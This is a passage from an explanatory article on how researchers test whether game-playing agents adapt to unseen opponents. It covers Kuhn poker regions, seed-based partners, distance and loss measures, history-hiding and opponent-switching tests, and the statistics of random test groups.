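Kuhn poker can be mapped completely in this way if the second player makes no obvious mistakes. Two numbers then describe that player: η, the probability of bluffing with the jack after a pass, and ξ, the probability of calling a bet with the queen. The first player's best response depends on three comparisons:

- With the jack, bet if ξ is below 1/3, and otherwise pass and fold to a bet.
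- With the queen, pass, then call a bet if η is above 1/3 and fold if it is below.
- With the king, bet if ξ is greater than η, and otherwise pass and call a bet.

These comparisons divide the square of possible opponents into six regions, each with one best response. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) chose six points in this square as training opponents, then drew six unseen opponents at random, one from each region. If the training points also cover all six regions, each unseen opponent behaves in a new way, but the best response to it is one the agent already needed in training. An agent could then pass the test by recognising which of six familiar responses to use, without working out a new one.

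An opponent that switches between two training styles is new as a whole, even if the agent has trained against both styles. A policy can depend on the history of a session, so "always rock for 100 rounds, then always scissors" is a single policy, and it never appears in a set of opponents that don't switch. The old bot that counters its opponent's most frequent move starts beating always-rock or always-scissors almost immediately. Against the switcher, it wins nearly all of the first 100 rounds and then loses about 100 in a row, because it keeps playing paper until scissors outnumber rocks in its count. In all of Jing and colleagues' 2025 tests, the opponent changes policy every 10 episodes, 90 times in total, even in the condition labelled "seen", where each policy comes from the training set. Their own agent identifies the opponent using only part of the previous episode, so evidence from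 before a switch misleads it for one episode at most.

Familiar opponents can also be out of distribution when an agent faces them together. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents that trained in the video game *Horizon Forbidden West* against one enemy at a time, out of 19 types. The paper counts a fight against an unseen enemy type as out of distribution, and also a fight against two Thunderjaws, even though the agent may know that type well. This is reasonable if the "opponent" is everything on the other side. The agent has to respond to what both enemies do together, and dodging one may mean walking into the other.

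The hardest case is an opponent that adapts to the agent. If it follows a fixed learning rule and starts afresh in each session, it still counts as a policy, because the rule gives a probability for each action after each possible history. A source could produce thousands of such learners, so an agent could train on some and meet others as same-source opponents. But the opponent's observed behaviour depends partly on how the agent plays. Two agents may see quite different play from the same adaptive opponent, so a researcher cannot tell how novel it will be to an agent from recordings of its games against other players. An opponent that also carries what it learned into the next session is a different policy each time. Jing and colleagues' 2026 benchmark avoids these complications by keeping every partner fixed, so that any adjustment comes from the agent alone.

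### What a new random seed adds

The easiest way to get a new opponent is to run the same training algorithm again with a different random seed. The seed changes the network's starting parameters, the situations it encounters in training and the random steps of the optimisation, but the resulting policy is often not very different from those of earlier runs.

Shih and colleagues measured this in a simple cooperative game with 1,000 states. In each state, two players each choose one of ten actions at the same time. They score a point if they choose the same action and it is one of the roughly three that count in that state. The only difficulty is that several choices are equally good, so a player has to predict which one its partner prefers. Shih and colleagues created 20 partners using the same algorithm with different seeds, then used 16 for training and 4 for testing.

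They then asked how many numbers it takes to describe a partner. The policies of the 16 training partners form a table of 1,000 × 10 × 16 probabilities. A model of rank r describes each partner with r numbers, and all partners share the rest of the model. If the partners had little in common, the fit would keep improving as r increased.

Instead, the error of the fit stayed at about 38 for ranks 1 to 3, dropped to about 22 at rank 4 and remained there up to rank 7, the highest they tried. Four numbers per partner therefore capture about as much as this kind of model can. Shih and colleagues used the same structure to adapt to new partners. Their agent's policy towards partner y has the form

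π(a | s, y) ∝ exp( Σₖ φₖ(y) · Gₖ(s, a) ), with k running from 1 to r,

where the functions Gₖ are common to all partners and the numbers φₖ(y) belong to one. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps every Gₖ fixed and adjusts only the φₖ to fit the partner's observed actions. With r = 4, this predicted the actions of the four test partners better than the four other methods they tried.

Low rank means that a partner's choices in different states are correlated, so a few observed choices reveal much about the others. In this sense, a partner trained with a new seed is a new mixture of behaviour patterns already seen in other partners. Partners can still act differently. If two of them chose independently among three equally good actions, they would match only about a third of the time. Shih and colleagues suggest two reasons for low rank. The game rules out most policies because they earn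 too little reward, and partners from one population, whether neural networks or people, tend to fall within a small part of the remaining policy space.

In another of their games, two players jointly steer a particle to a target, and a new seed made even less difference. Agents playing with themselves scored 313, while the low-rank agent scored 297 with new partners before adapting and 303 afterwards. Four states of a card game or a kitchen game may be less predictable from one another. The rank of 4 also comes from one simple game and 16 partners, so it should not be applied to harder games.

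Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to seed-based tests on similar grounds in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They argue that generating training and test partners with the same method gives the two groups similar distributions, which makes the evaluation less reliable. Their comparison of common test partners therefore does not count self-play agents as properly unseen. It does count random agents as unseen, but whether any type of opponent is unseen depends on what the tested agent trained with. Random agents are unseen for an agent that trained with skilled partners, but not for In-Context Exploiter, which trained against random ones.

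### Measuring the distance between opponents

Since neither a new name nor a new source guarantees a new challenge, some researchers measure how far apart opponents are. The most direct approach compares behaviour. Jing and colleagues (2026) use the Hamming distance, the share of N sampled states in which two policies choose different actions:

d(σ, τ) = 1 − (1/N) Σₛ 1{σ(s) = τ(s)}

One study compared 80 learned partners with four families of hand-written partners, using five versions of each family. The average distance between the learned partners and a hand-written family was typically above 0.5. The study concludes that an agent trained with the learned partners cannot handle the hand-written ones by interpolating between partners it knows.

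The distances support a weaker conclusion, that the two groups often act differently. Some disagreements have no consequences. A cook who walks left and then up disagrees twice with one who walks up and then left, but both reach the same stove. Randomness also inflates the measure. Two players who each choose uniformly among Overcooked's six actions disagree in five states out of six on average, even though they follow the same policy. The distances also depend on which states are sampled. Jing and colleagues took theirs from games in which one cook acted at random, and a competent pair may spend most of its time in other situations.

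Comparing whole games instead of single actions avoids some of this. The 2025 framework by Jing and colleagues rewards a population of opponents for being recognisable. It maximises the mutual information between an opponent's index in the population and its sequence of observations and actions, which is high when an opponent can be identified from a record of its play. However, opponents can be distinguishable without calling for different replies. If an opponent starts every game with a pointless but distinctive move, it is perfectly recognisable, but the best reply to it may be the same as to any other.

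Best-response distance addresses that problem by comparing the best responses to different opponents. Wang and colleagues found that choosing test partners for variety in the best responses to them gave a more varied set of replies than choosing them for variety in their own behaviour. Outside small games, however, each best response requires a separate training run and is only approximate.

Comparing only the best responses to two opponents can also mislead. Lauffer and colleagues note that strategically equivalent policies can give different payoffs, and they define a stricter relation that also requires equal payoffs. In Kuhn poker, the opponents (η = 0.5, ξ = 0.9) and (η = 0.4, ξ = 0.6) have the same best response, but it earns 1/15 of a chip a hand against the first and nothing against the second. Conversely, if ξ is 0.5, moving η from 0.32 to 0.34 changes the best response with the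 queen from folding to calling, but an agent that keeps folding loses only about 1/300 of a chip a hand.

The size of that loss is a more informative measure. If β(σ) is a best response to σ, the cost of treating τ as though it were σ is

c(σ → τ) = u(β(τ), τ) − u(β(σ), τ).

Unlike Hamming distance, this loss can change when the training and test opponents are swapped. In He and colleagues' soccer game, the agent trained against the attacking style gave up 0.024 points a game when it met the defensive style, while the agent trained against the defensive style gave up 1.169 when it met the attacking one. Both agents only approximate a best response, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. An unseen opponent can therefore be an easy or a hard test, depending on which of the two styles the agent trained against.

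A measure based on replies doesn't capture how long an agent needs to recognise its opponent. Always-rock and always-paper call for different replies, paper and scissors, and one round is enough to tell them apart. A bot that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors and another that plays 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors call for the same two replies, but one round shifts the odds between them by at most 4 to 3. An agent that starts undecided needs about 100 rounds on average to reach odds of 19 to 1, which in many experiments is the whole session. A measure based on behaviour reflects this difficulty better, because the move distributions of the two mixed bots overlap by 90%, while those of always-rock and always-paper don't overlap at all.

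## Telling adaptation from memorised and fixed play

A good score against an opponent, however new, leaves open how the agent earned it. The agent may have learned any of four things:

- habits that work only with its training co-players
- stored replies, one for each opponent it can recognise
- a fixed policy that does well against most opponents
- inference, which means working out a good reply from what a new opponent does during the session

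A policy is fixed here if it ignores the earlier games of a session. A fixed poker policy still responds to bets within a hand, but after 1,000 hands against a reckless opponent it plays exactly as it did in the first. Stored replies and inference both count as adaptation because they depend on what the opponent has done. They lead to different play when an opponent calls for a reply that the agent never learned. One agent can combine several of the four.

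### Habits that suit one partner

An early demonstration of habits came from training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had pairs of agents learn together in laser tag, a game on a small map in which a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. Each agent saw only the area around it and learned as though its partner were part of the scenery. Every run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The researchers then paired each player 1 with each player 2 and recorded the two players' combined score, averaged over 100 games. With three runs, the pairings form this matrix:

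| | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, run 1** | trained together | strangers | strangers |
| **Player 1, run 2** | strangers | trained together | strangers |
| **Player 1, run 3** | strangers | strangers | trained together |

Lanctot and colleagues call this a joint policy correlation matrix. If D̄ is the average score on the diagonal and Ō the average of all the other cells, the share of the score that a pair loses by being strangers is

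R = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

On the smallest map, D̄ was 30.44 and Ō was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where each agent saw less of the game, the loss was more than 60% on one and 71.7% on the other. These losses occurred even though the new partners had learned the same game with the same algorithm, which made them about as similar to the original partners as new partners can be. In the particle-steering game that Shih and colleagues tested, new partners made a difference of only about 5%, so the harm from a new seed depends heavily on the game.

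Two other games showed almost no loss. In one, where players collected apples, pairs who had trained together scored 147.34 and strangers scored 146.89. In the other, where players had to find their way to separate destinations, the loss was about 2%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination. A small loss can therefore mean either that an agent copes well with strangers or only that its partner hardly affects its score.

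Training the agents against mixtures of other policies gave them more varied partners and reduced the loss to 5.5% on the smallest laser tag map and 15.0% on the largest.

The combined score is no use in zero-sum games such as poker or rock-paper-scissors, where the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Lanctot and colleagues also give a general version that treats each player's payoff separately. But when agents that did not train together play a zero-sum game, player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, so the two results always cancel out. Researchers need other ways to look for habits in these games.

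### Three agents in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that agents train against two opponents, always-rock and always-paper, and that three different agents come out of the process.

- The stored-reply agent opens with paper. If the opponent's first move is paper, it plays scissors for the rest of the session. Otherwise it stays with paper.
- The beat-the-last-move agent also opens with paper, then plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move, as CopyBot does.
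- The uniform random agent plays each move with probability one third.

The table shows their average points per round, excluding the first. The rotating opponent repeats the sequence rock, scissors, paper, and the equilibrium opponent plays at random.

| Agent | Always rock (training) | Always paper (training) | Always scissors | Rotating | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored reply** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
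| **Beat the last move** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Uniform random** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best response** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Matches against the training opponents identify the random agent but don't distinguish the stored-reply agent from the adaptive one. Matches against always-scissors, a held-out opponent, do distinguish them, because the stored-reply agent has no suitable reply stored and loses every round. Matches against the equilibrium opponent don't distinguish any of the agents, since even a best response earns 0 on average.

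The beat-the-last-move agent fails against the rotating opponent because it answers rock with paper just as the opponent moves on to scissors. Its rule works only if the opponent repeats its last move, which both training opponents always did. The agent does adapt, and it can beat constant opponents it has never met, but it has not learned to adapt to opponents in general. An agent that recorded which move follows which would beat the rotating opponent from the fifth round onwards, and any constant opponent from the third, but it would have trouble with opponents that respond to its own moves. An agent's ability to infer how its opponent plays always covers some class of opponents, which may be wide or narrow.

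Averaging scores over the held-out opponents would hide most of this. The beat-the-last-move agent averages 0 over always-scissors and the rotating opponent, the same as an agent that ignores its opponent.

### Why beating new opponents is not enough

Researchers who see an agent win against held-out opponents may be tempted by this argument:

1. The agent never met these opponents in training, so it has no stored reply for them.
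2. It makes a profit against them.
3. Without a stored reply, an agent can profit from an opponent only by working out a reply during the session.
4. Therefore the agent adapts.

The first premise rules out only replies that the agent learned against these particular opponents. A reply it learned against another opponent may suit them just as well. In Kuhn poker, for example, whole regions of the opponent space share a single best response. The second premise can be checked by measurement. The third is false, because a fixed policy can profit from an opponent without working out anything about it.

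An agent can beat held-out opponents without adapting to them. In their tests of AlphaExploitem, Murgoci and colleagues wrote 12 held-out opponents for Leduc hold'em and, for reference, had an equilibrium policy play them too. This policy does not use information from earlier hands, yet it made a profit against all 12, ranging from 0.19 to 0.76 chips a hand and averaging 0.53. It averaged only 0.41 against the eight opponents in AlphaExploitem's training set, so someone who saw only these scores might think it was an agent that generalises unusually well.

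The argument needs a higher bar than making a profit. For a group of n opponents, the right one is the most that any fixed policy could average:

F = max over fixed π of (1/n) Σᵢ u(π, σᵢ)

F is what a best response earns against an opponent redrawn from the group before every game, and in a small game a computer can calculate it exactly. An agent that reliably averages more than F must be using information from earlier games in the session. Against always-rock and always-paper, F is 0.5, because always playing paper earns 1 against the first and 0 against the second. Adding always-scissors to the group lowers F to 0, although an agent that recognised each opponent could still earn almost 1.

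A score above F rules out a fixed policy, but not memorised replies. A score below F is mostly inconclusive, because the agent may be adapting badly. Four other tests measure more directly whether and how an agent uses what it has seen.

### Hiding the session history

If an agent's play depends on the history of the session, removing that history should lower its score, whereas a fixed policy would score the same. Murgoci and colleagues designed AlphaExploitem so that they could run this test cleanly.

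AlphaExploitem extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker program that learned by playing against its own past versions and used only information from the current hand. Besides the cards and the current hand's bets, AlphaExploitem receives a record of every completed hand against the same opponent. One transformer condenses each past hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a summary of the session. The current hand never passes through this part of the network, so the researchers can blank out the record without changing anything else.

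AlphaExploitem learned by PPO from a mixture of games against three kinds of opponent:

- a league of its own best past versions, five of them in Leduc hold'em, which a new version joins by achieving a higher rating than the weakest member
- a buffer of other past versions, 25 in Leduc hold'em, which supplies opponents with a wider range of flaws
- hand-written weak players, eight in Leduc hold'em and seven in Kuhn poker

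The past versions could use their own records of the session, so some training opponents also adapted. The hand-written training opponents imitate recognisable human styles. In Leduc hold'em, the "maniac" raises 95% of the time, the "folder" folds 95% of the time when it can, and the "calling station" always calls. Several of the 12 held-out opponents are milder versions of these, such as a maniac that raises 75% of the time. Others are stranger, such as one that usually bluffs without a pair and mostly just calls with one. The paper calls all 12 out-of-distribution but also describes them as new combinations or perturbations of the training styles.

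The table shows average winnings over eight training runs, in chips per hand. The paper uses "chips" and "big blinds" interchangeably. The table also includes the equilibrium policy for comparison.

| | Training opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Leduc hold'em, history visible** | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| **Leduc hold'em, history hidden** | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| **Leduc hold'em, equilibrium policy** | 0.41 | 0.53 |
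| **Kuhn poker, history visible** | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| **Kuhn poker, history hidden** | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| **Kuhn poker, equilibrium policy** | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Hiding the history from the agent cut its winnings in Leduc hold'em by about half in both groups, so the agent was not just playing one good fixed policy.

With the history hidden, AlphaExploitem still earned 0.13 more than the equilibrium policy against the training opponents, but 0.01 less against the held-out ones. Murgoci and colleagues write that it stayed noticeably above the equilibrium level in both groups, but their figures support this only for the training group. AlphaExploitem therefore seems to have learned some fixed habits that helped against its training opponents but gave it no advantage over equilibrium play against new ones. The part of its play that depended on history transferred much better, adding 0.56 in the training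 group and 0.64 in the held-out group.

In Kuhn poker, history accounted for an even larger share of the winnings, about three-quarters in the training group. The researchers suggest that a single hand reveals very little about an opponent's style. The fall from 0.38 to 0.10 against held-out opponents does not by itself show poor generalisation, because two of the seven play at or close to equilibrium and offer almost nothing to win. The held-out figure may be slightly too high, though, because the agent's training settings were chosen partly on held-out reward.

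Murgoci and colleagues caution that nothing in training forces the network to play sensibly without a history, so the lower score reflects only how this particular network plays from the cards and the current bets. They still treat the gap between the two scores as a lower bound on what the history contributes, partly because the hidden-history policy already exploits opponents more than equilibrium play does. That reasoning takes equilibrium play as the baseline, and it fails for the held-out opponents, against whom the hidden-history policy did no better than equilibrium play.

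If the baseline is the best fixed policy, which earns F, the gap is an upper bound on the gain from adaptation. The agent with its history hidden plays a fixed policy, so it can't earn more than F, and a better fixed policy would leave a smaller gap. The paper does not report F. The closest comparison is with a network trained on the same mixture of opponents but with no input for past hands. AlphaExploitem outscored that network in both Leduc groups, so the whole gap is unlikely to come from the agent playing badly without its usual input.

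### Stored replies that fit new opponents

Hiding the history can't separate stored replies from inference, because an agent needs the history for both. If AlphaExploitem treats the milder maniac as a maniac and plays the reply it learned in training, hiding the history reduces its winnings just as much as if it had worked out a new reply. Murgoci and colleagues take the similar gains in both groups as a sign that the network learned features of whole classes of opponents rather than memorising individuals. That is plausible, but a stored reply for each class would produce the same result. Even the strange bluffer may not require a new reply, since a player who has learned to call a maniac's raises with modest hands would probably profit by doing the same against the bluffer.

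Researchers can also replace the history with one from a different opponent. An agent that relies on the history's content should then choose the wrong reply, and may do worse than with no history at all. Ostrow, Yang and Seo made a similar change inside a network in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*. They used matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two coins, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one round to the next, against 310 algorithmic opponents from three classes. After 20 rounds, the network's internal state revealed the class of a training opponent with 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted that state towards the state for a different opponent, the network's winnings fell to the level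 of chance.

They then tested the network against 193 opponents from five other classes and compared its internal states with those from training. They distinguished three cases:

- template matching, where the state is very close to the one for a particular training opponent
- interpolation, where it is close to the state for the member of a known class that best imitates the new opponent
- extrapolation, where it is far from both

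Of the 193 new opponents, 129 fell under template matching and 42 under extrapolation. So even with opponents from different classes, the network mostly ended up in a state it also used for a known opponent. The exact counts depend on a cut-off distance that the researchers chose from their data, and similar internal states don't guarantee identical play. Ostrow and colleagues are tentative about whether the remaining cases are real extrapolation. Still, their method shows that an agent can adapt well to many new opponents while mostly reusing what it has stored.

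### Plotting the score over a session

Plotting the score game by game shows when the agent earned its points, which a session's average does not. A fixed policy should give a flat line against an opponent that doesn't change. An agent using stored replies should show a jump as soon as it recognises its opponent, and one relying on inference should show a climb whose speed depends on how much the opponent reveals. A flat line at a low score is strong evidence against useful adaptation. Jing and colleagues found this pattern when they tested in-context learners with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked.

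A rising line is harder to interpret, because the agent may not be adapting to its opponent. A network that learned by imitating records of improving play may improve from game to game whatever its opponent does, as could have happened with In-Context Exploiter. The agent may also be learning something about the game that would help against anyone. One way to check is to draw a new opponent before every game. If the score still rises as fast, the agent is not learning about a particular opponent.

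Plotting a running average can make a sudden improvement look gradual. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plots the average score over all games so far. If an agent scores 0 in its first game and 4 in every later one, it has finished learning after one game, but its running average over the first five games is 0, 2, 2.7, 3 and 3.2. A plot of each game's own score would show the jump.

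### Switching opponents midway

An agent that has settled on a reply should do worse if its opponent suddenly changes strategy. For example, an opponent might play rock for 50 rounds and then paper for 50. The stored-reply agent from the earlier example wins the first 50 rounds and draws the rest because it keeps playing paper. The beat-the-last-move agent draws one round after the switch and then starts winning again, for a total of 99 points. The test separates the two agents even though both trained against both halves of this opponent. However, an agent that keeps checking which of its stored replies fits best would also pass, so the test shows whether an agent can change its reply during play, not whether it can handle an unfamiliar opponent.

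Ostrow and colleagues found that their network adjusted within about 20 rounds of its opponent changing. The network had been trained on such changes, which came without notice every 150 rounds throughout training.

Cai and colleagues ran a more elaborate version with MemoPilot, a language model that writes notes for another language model, which plays the games. The player is a frozen copy of the openly available Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and has no memory of earlier games. After each game, MemoPilot reads the transcript and its previous notes, then writes new ones that include advice for the player. During training, MemoPilot's reward for a set of notes is the player's score in the next game.

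The researchers used two games. A game of rock-paper-scissors lasts six rounds, and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. In a game of limit Texas hold'em, the players play two hands with the same cards, swapping places after the first, and the score is total chips won. The opponents are copies of the same language model following written strategies. The held-out strategies, 32 for rock-paper-scissors and nine for poker, keep the general intent of the training ones but change what triggers a move or when the opponent reveals its plan. One poker strategy, for instance, is to play passively at first and then raise aggressively in the third round of betting.

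In the switching test, the player faced opponent A for five games and then opponent B for five more, while MemoPilot kept updating the same notes. The table gives the average score per game against B.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| **No notes at all** | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| **Five games against B, starting without notes** | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| **After five games against A** | 2.56 | 3.26 |
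| **After five earlier games against B** | 5.22 | 3.58 |

In rock-paper-scissors, notes about the wrong opponent hurt play and notes about the right one helped a lot, so the notes must have contained information about particular opponents. The harm is larger than the table suggests, because a player who starts without notes has to play its first game unaided. If the result of that game matches the "no notes" row, the other four average about 4.0, compared with 2.56 after the switch.

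In poker, however, five games against A helped the player against B almost as much as five games against B. Cai and colleagues conclude that MemoPilot can revise its earlier beliefs, but advice that helps against many opponents would explain the result just as well. Without notes, the player loses chips on average, so it probably has weaknesses that matter against many opponents. In one example that the paper prints in full, the advice is not to fold to raises and to raise more often, which could help against B even if MemoPilot had learned it from A. Freezing the notes when the opponent switches from A to B would show how much of the score comes from revising them.

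A separate poker test suggests that some of the notes do concern particular opponents. The average score was 2.03 against a single opponent, 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. Cai and colleagues explain that MemoPilot revises its notes only after evidence builds up, which keeps it from overreacting to one unlucky game but leaves its notes outdated after a switch.

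### Scoring forecasts of the next move

The tests described so far judge an agent by its winnings. Researchers can also ask the agent what it expects its opponent to do and compare the answer with the opponent's actual strategy. This is easiest when the agent is a language model, which can state a forecast in words, and the opponent is a computer program, whose probabilities the researchers know exactly.

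Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, did this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if they choose the same place and otherwise loses one, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model chooses each place. More complex ones also model how the other player is learning about them. For every round t, the program contains two numbers that the researchers can check against the model's answers: the probability qₜ that the opponent will choose place 1, and the opponent's belief bₜ about how likely the model is to do so. A forecast q̂ₜ is scored by its average squared error over N rounds,

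(1/N) Σₜ (q̂ₜ − qₜ)²,

and an answer of 0.5 every time serves as a baseline, because it requires no knowledge of the opponent.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of winning replies. Before this training, it lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker against the most complex of its training opponents, and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. Choosing at random would average 0 in either role, so these large gains may come mainly from the model no longer being predictable, rather than from adapting to its opponent. It was still predictable to some opponents, since it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model it had not trained with.

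A version of the agent trained with a longer answer format also improved its play, but it forecast the opponent's choices poorly. Its average squared error fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after, still far above the 0.052 from always answering 0.5. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than always answering 0.5, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011. These figures come from only six recorded matches of ten rounds each.

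An agent can play better and still forecast badly, because the best move depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. Suppose the opponent will choose place 1 with probability 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 makes the right choice with a squared error of 0.16, while one that forecasts 0.49 makes the wrong choice with a squared error of only 0.0036. A poor forecast score therefore does not prove that an agent fails to adapt. The beat-the-last-move agent needs no forecast to exploit a constant opponent. Xie and colleagues accept better play as evidence that an agent adapts, but not that it can track what an opponent believes.

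The researchers trained the small model further on the opponent's true probabilities and gave it the opponent's type and settings. Its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the baseline of 0.059 for those matches. On a fresh set of matches, withholding the type and settings raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. It had learned how known types of opponent behave, but it could not reliably identify from the history which one it was facing. Leaving out the type and settings in half of the training examples reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

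GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, was similarly better at using information than at inferring it. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant answer. When the researchers replaced these reports with the correct beliefs on 54 decisions from recorded matches, the share in which the model chose the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Correct beliefs also led to much better choices than beliefs shuffled between rounds, so the improvement depended on the content of the beliefs and not just on having an extra number. However, a simple rule about which way the belief points would be enough to produce this improvement, and none of the 54 decisions affected what the opponent did next.

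An agent can score poorly even when it knows its opponent well, because it may fail to turn that knowledge into good moves. When Cai and colleagues gave their frozen player the opponent's actual written strategy, its rock-paper-scissors score rose only from 0.43 to 0.75, far below the 3.28 it reached with MemoPilot's notes. An agent's moves also don't always follow from its stated predictions. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B played as seeker and gave both a prediction and a best move, the move was the correct response to that prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions.

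## What a random or held-out group shows, and how to compare scores

Hiding an agent's session history or switching its opponent midway takes an extra experiment. Most papers also report a simpler measure, the agent's average score against a group of held-out opponents, often randomly generated. How much you can learn from that average depends on how the researchers made the opponents, how many they used and how much each one could lose.

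### What random sampling produces

Suppose a researcher generates opponents for rock-paper-scissors by drawing the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors (r, p and s) uniformly from all combinations that add up to 1. Each opponent keeps its probabilities for a whole session. Against such an opponent, rock earns an average of s − p a round, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r.

Over the whole source, r, p and s each average 1/3. All three moves therefore earn 0 on average, and so does every fixed policy. An agent that knew each opponent's probabilities in advance would do much better, earning 4/9 of a point a round:

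1. Paper is the best reply when r − s is at least as large as both s − p and p − r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these conditions simplify to s ≤ 1/3 and r ≥ 1/3.
2. Picture every possible opponent as a point in a triangle, with always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors at the corners. The opponents for which paper is best fill a four-sided region. Its corners, written as (r, p, s), are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 0, 1/3), where paper earns 0, 1/3, 1 and 1/3.
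3. A line from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0, 0) cuts this region into two triangles. Paper's payoff changes linearly across each triangle, so its average there is the average of its values at the three corners. For both triangles, that is (0 + 1/3 + 1)/3 = 4/9.
4. By symmetry, the same holds where rock or scissors is best, so the overall average is also 4/9.

An agent that averages clearly more than 0 against a large group of this kind must be using what its opponents did in earlier rounds, but it may be using very little of that history. After one observed move, the opponent repeats that move with an average probability of 1/2 and plays each other move with an average probability of 1/4. The beat-the-last-move agent remembers only one move, but it therefore earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round, more than half of what perfect knowledge would earn.

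Random opponents in poker are a much weaker test of adaptation, because they share weaknesses. A fixed policy's average winnings against a large group equal its winnings against the group's average member. In rock-paper-scissors, that average member plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium policy. In poker, if the researcher draws action probabilities separately at every information set, as Li and colleagues did for In-Context Exploiter, and favours no action, the average member chooses uniformly among the legal actions at every decision. It therefore plays very badly, folding strong hands as often as weak ones.

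Murgoci and colleagues included this player among AlphaExploitem's training opponents in Leduc hold'em. Their equilibrium policy, which isn't designed to exploit opponents, earns about 0.66 chips a hand against it. A best response to this player earns 2.375 chips a hand, more than a best response to any of the other seven training opponents earns.

That best response is a fixed policy. It would average about 2.4 chips a hand against a large group of randomly generated opponents without adapting. This is a very good result, and betting every hand in Kuhn poker would likewise do very well against such a group.

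The word "random" also covers many distributions. If every rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats one randomly chosen move, fixed policies still average 0, but the average ceiling rises from 4/9 to 1. If the researcher instead sets each opponent's move probabilities by drawing three numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum, more opponents play the three moves about equally often, and the ceiling falls below 4/9. A score against "random opponents" means little unless the paper gives the distribution they were drawn from.

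Chong, Tiño and Yao point out in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* that many of the strategies in a game may also be poor. They made a harder test group for the iterated prisoner's dilemma by repeatedly generating a large population of strategies and keeping only the best one. The agents they tested did worse against this group than against an unselected random sample.

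Even a good group of test opponents can't show whether an agent adapts to them if the score doesn't reward adapting. In a follow-up, *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues counted a game of prisoner's dilemma as a win whenever a strategy earned more than its opponent, even if both earned little. Always defecting maximises the number of wins against any distribution of opponents, and the strategies their algorithm found defected all or nearly all of the time.

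### The opponent is the unit of sampling

Chong, Tiño and Yao wanted a measure of how well a strategy does in general, as opposed to how well it does against the strategies it evolved alongside. They define generalisation performance as a policy's mean score over all test strategies, weighted by the probability P(σ) of drawing each one:

G(π) = Σ_σ P(σ) · u(π, σ)

Computers can calculate this exactly only for small games. In a prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation instead of two, there are 59,049 deterministic strategies that react only to the previous round. With four levels there are about 17 billion. Chong and colleagues therefore estimate G from N randomly drawn opponents:

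Ĝ(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ u(π, σᵢ)

If all scores lie within a range of width R, then for any margin ε,

P( |Ĝ − G| ≥ ε ) ≤ R² / (4Nε²).

This bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality and doesn't depend on the complexity of the game or on how the agent learned. It also doesn't depend on how many games the agent plays against each of the N opponents, because it assumes each u(π, σᵢ) is known.

Researchers often use about 20 opponents and play a very large number of games against each. Suppose they test always-paper in this way against 20 of the random rock-paper-scissors opponents. Its true average over the source is 0. Its expected payoff differs from opponent to opponent with a variance of 1/6, and the luck of individual rounds adds a variance of 1/2 per round. With m rounds against each opponent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is

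√( (1/6 + 1/(2m)) / 20 ).

| Rounds against each opponent | Total rounds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 0.183 |
| **10** | 200 | 0.104 |
| **100** | 2,000 | 0.093 |
| **1,000** | 20,000 | 0.091 |
| **10,000** | 200,000 | 0.091 |

Playing more than about 100 rounds hardly reduces the error, because the rest comes from which 20 opponents the researchers drew. In about one group in six, always-paper will average more than 0.09, which could look like slight adaptation. A researcher who treated the 20,000 rounds as independent observations would calculate a standard error of 0.006, about 16 times too small, and would confidently mistake that average for adaptation.

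For the same total number of rounds, playing more opponents gives a more precise estimate than playing longer against each one. Spreading 2,000 rounds over 200 opponents instead of 20 reduces the standard error from 0.093 to 0.033. If the agent adapts, though, each session still has to be long enough for the adaptation to show.

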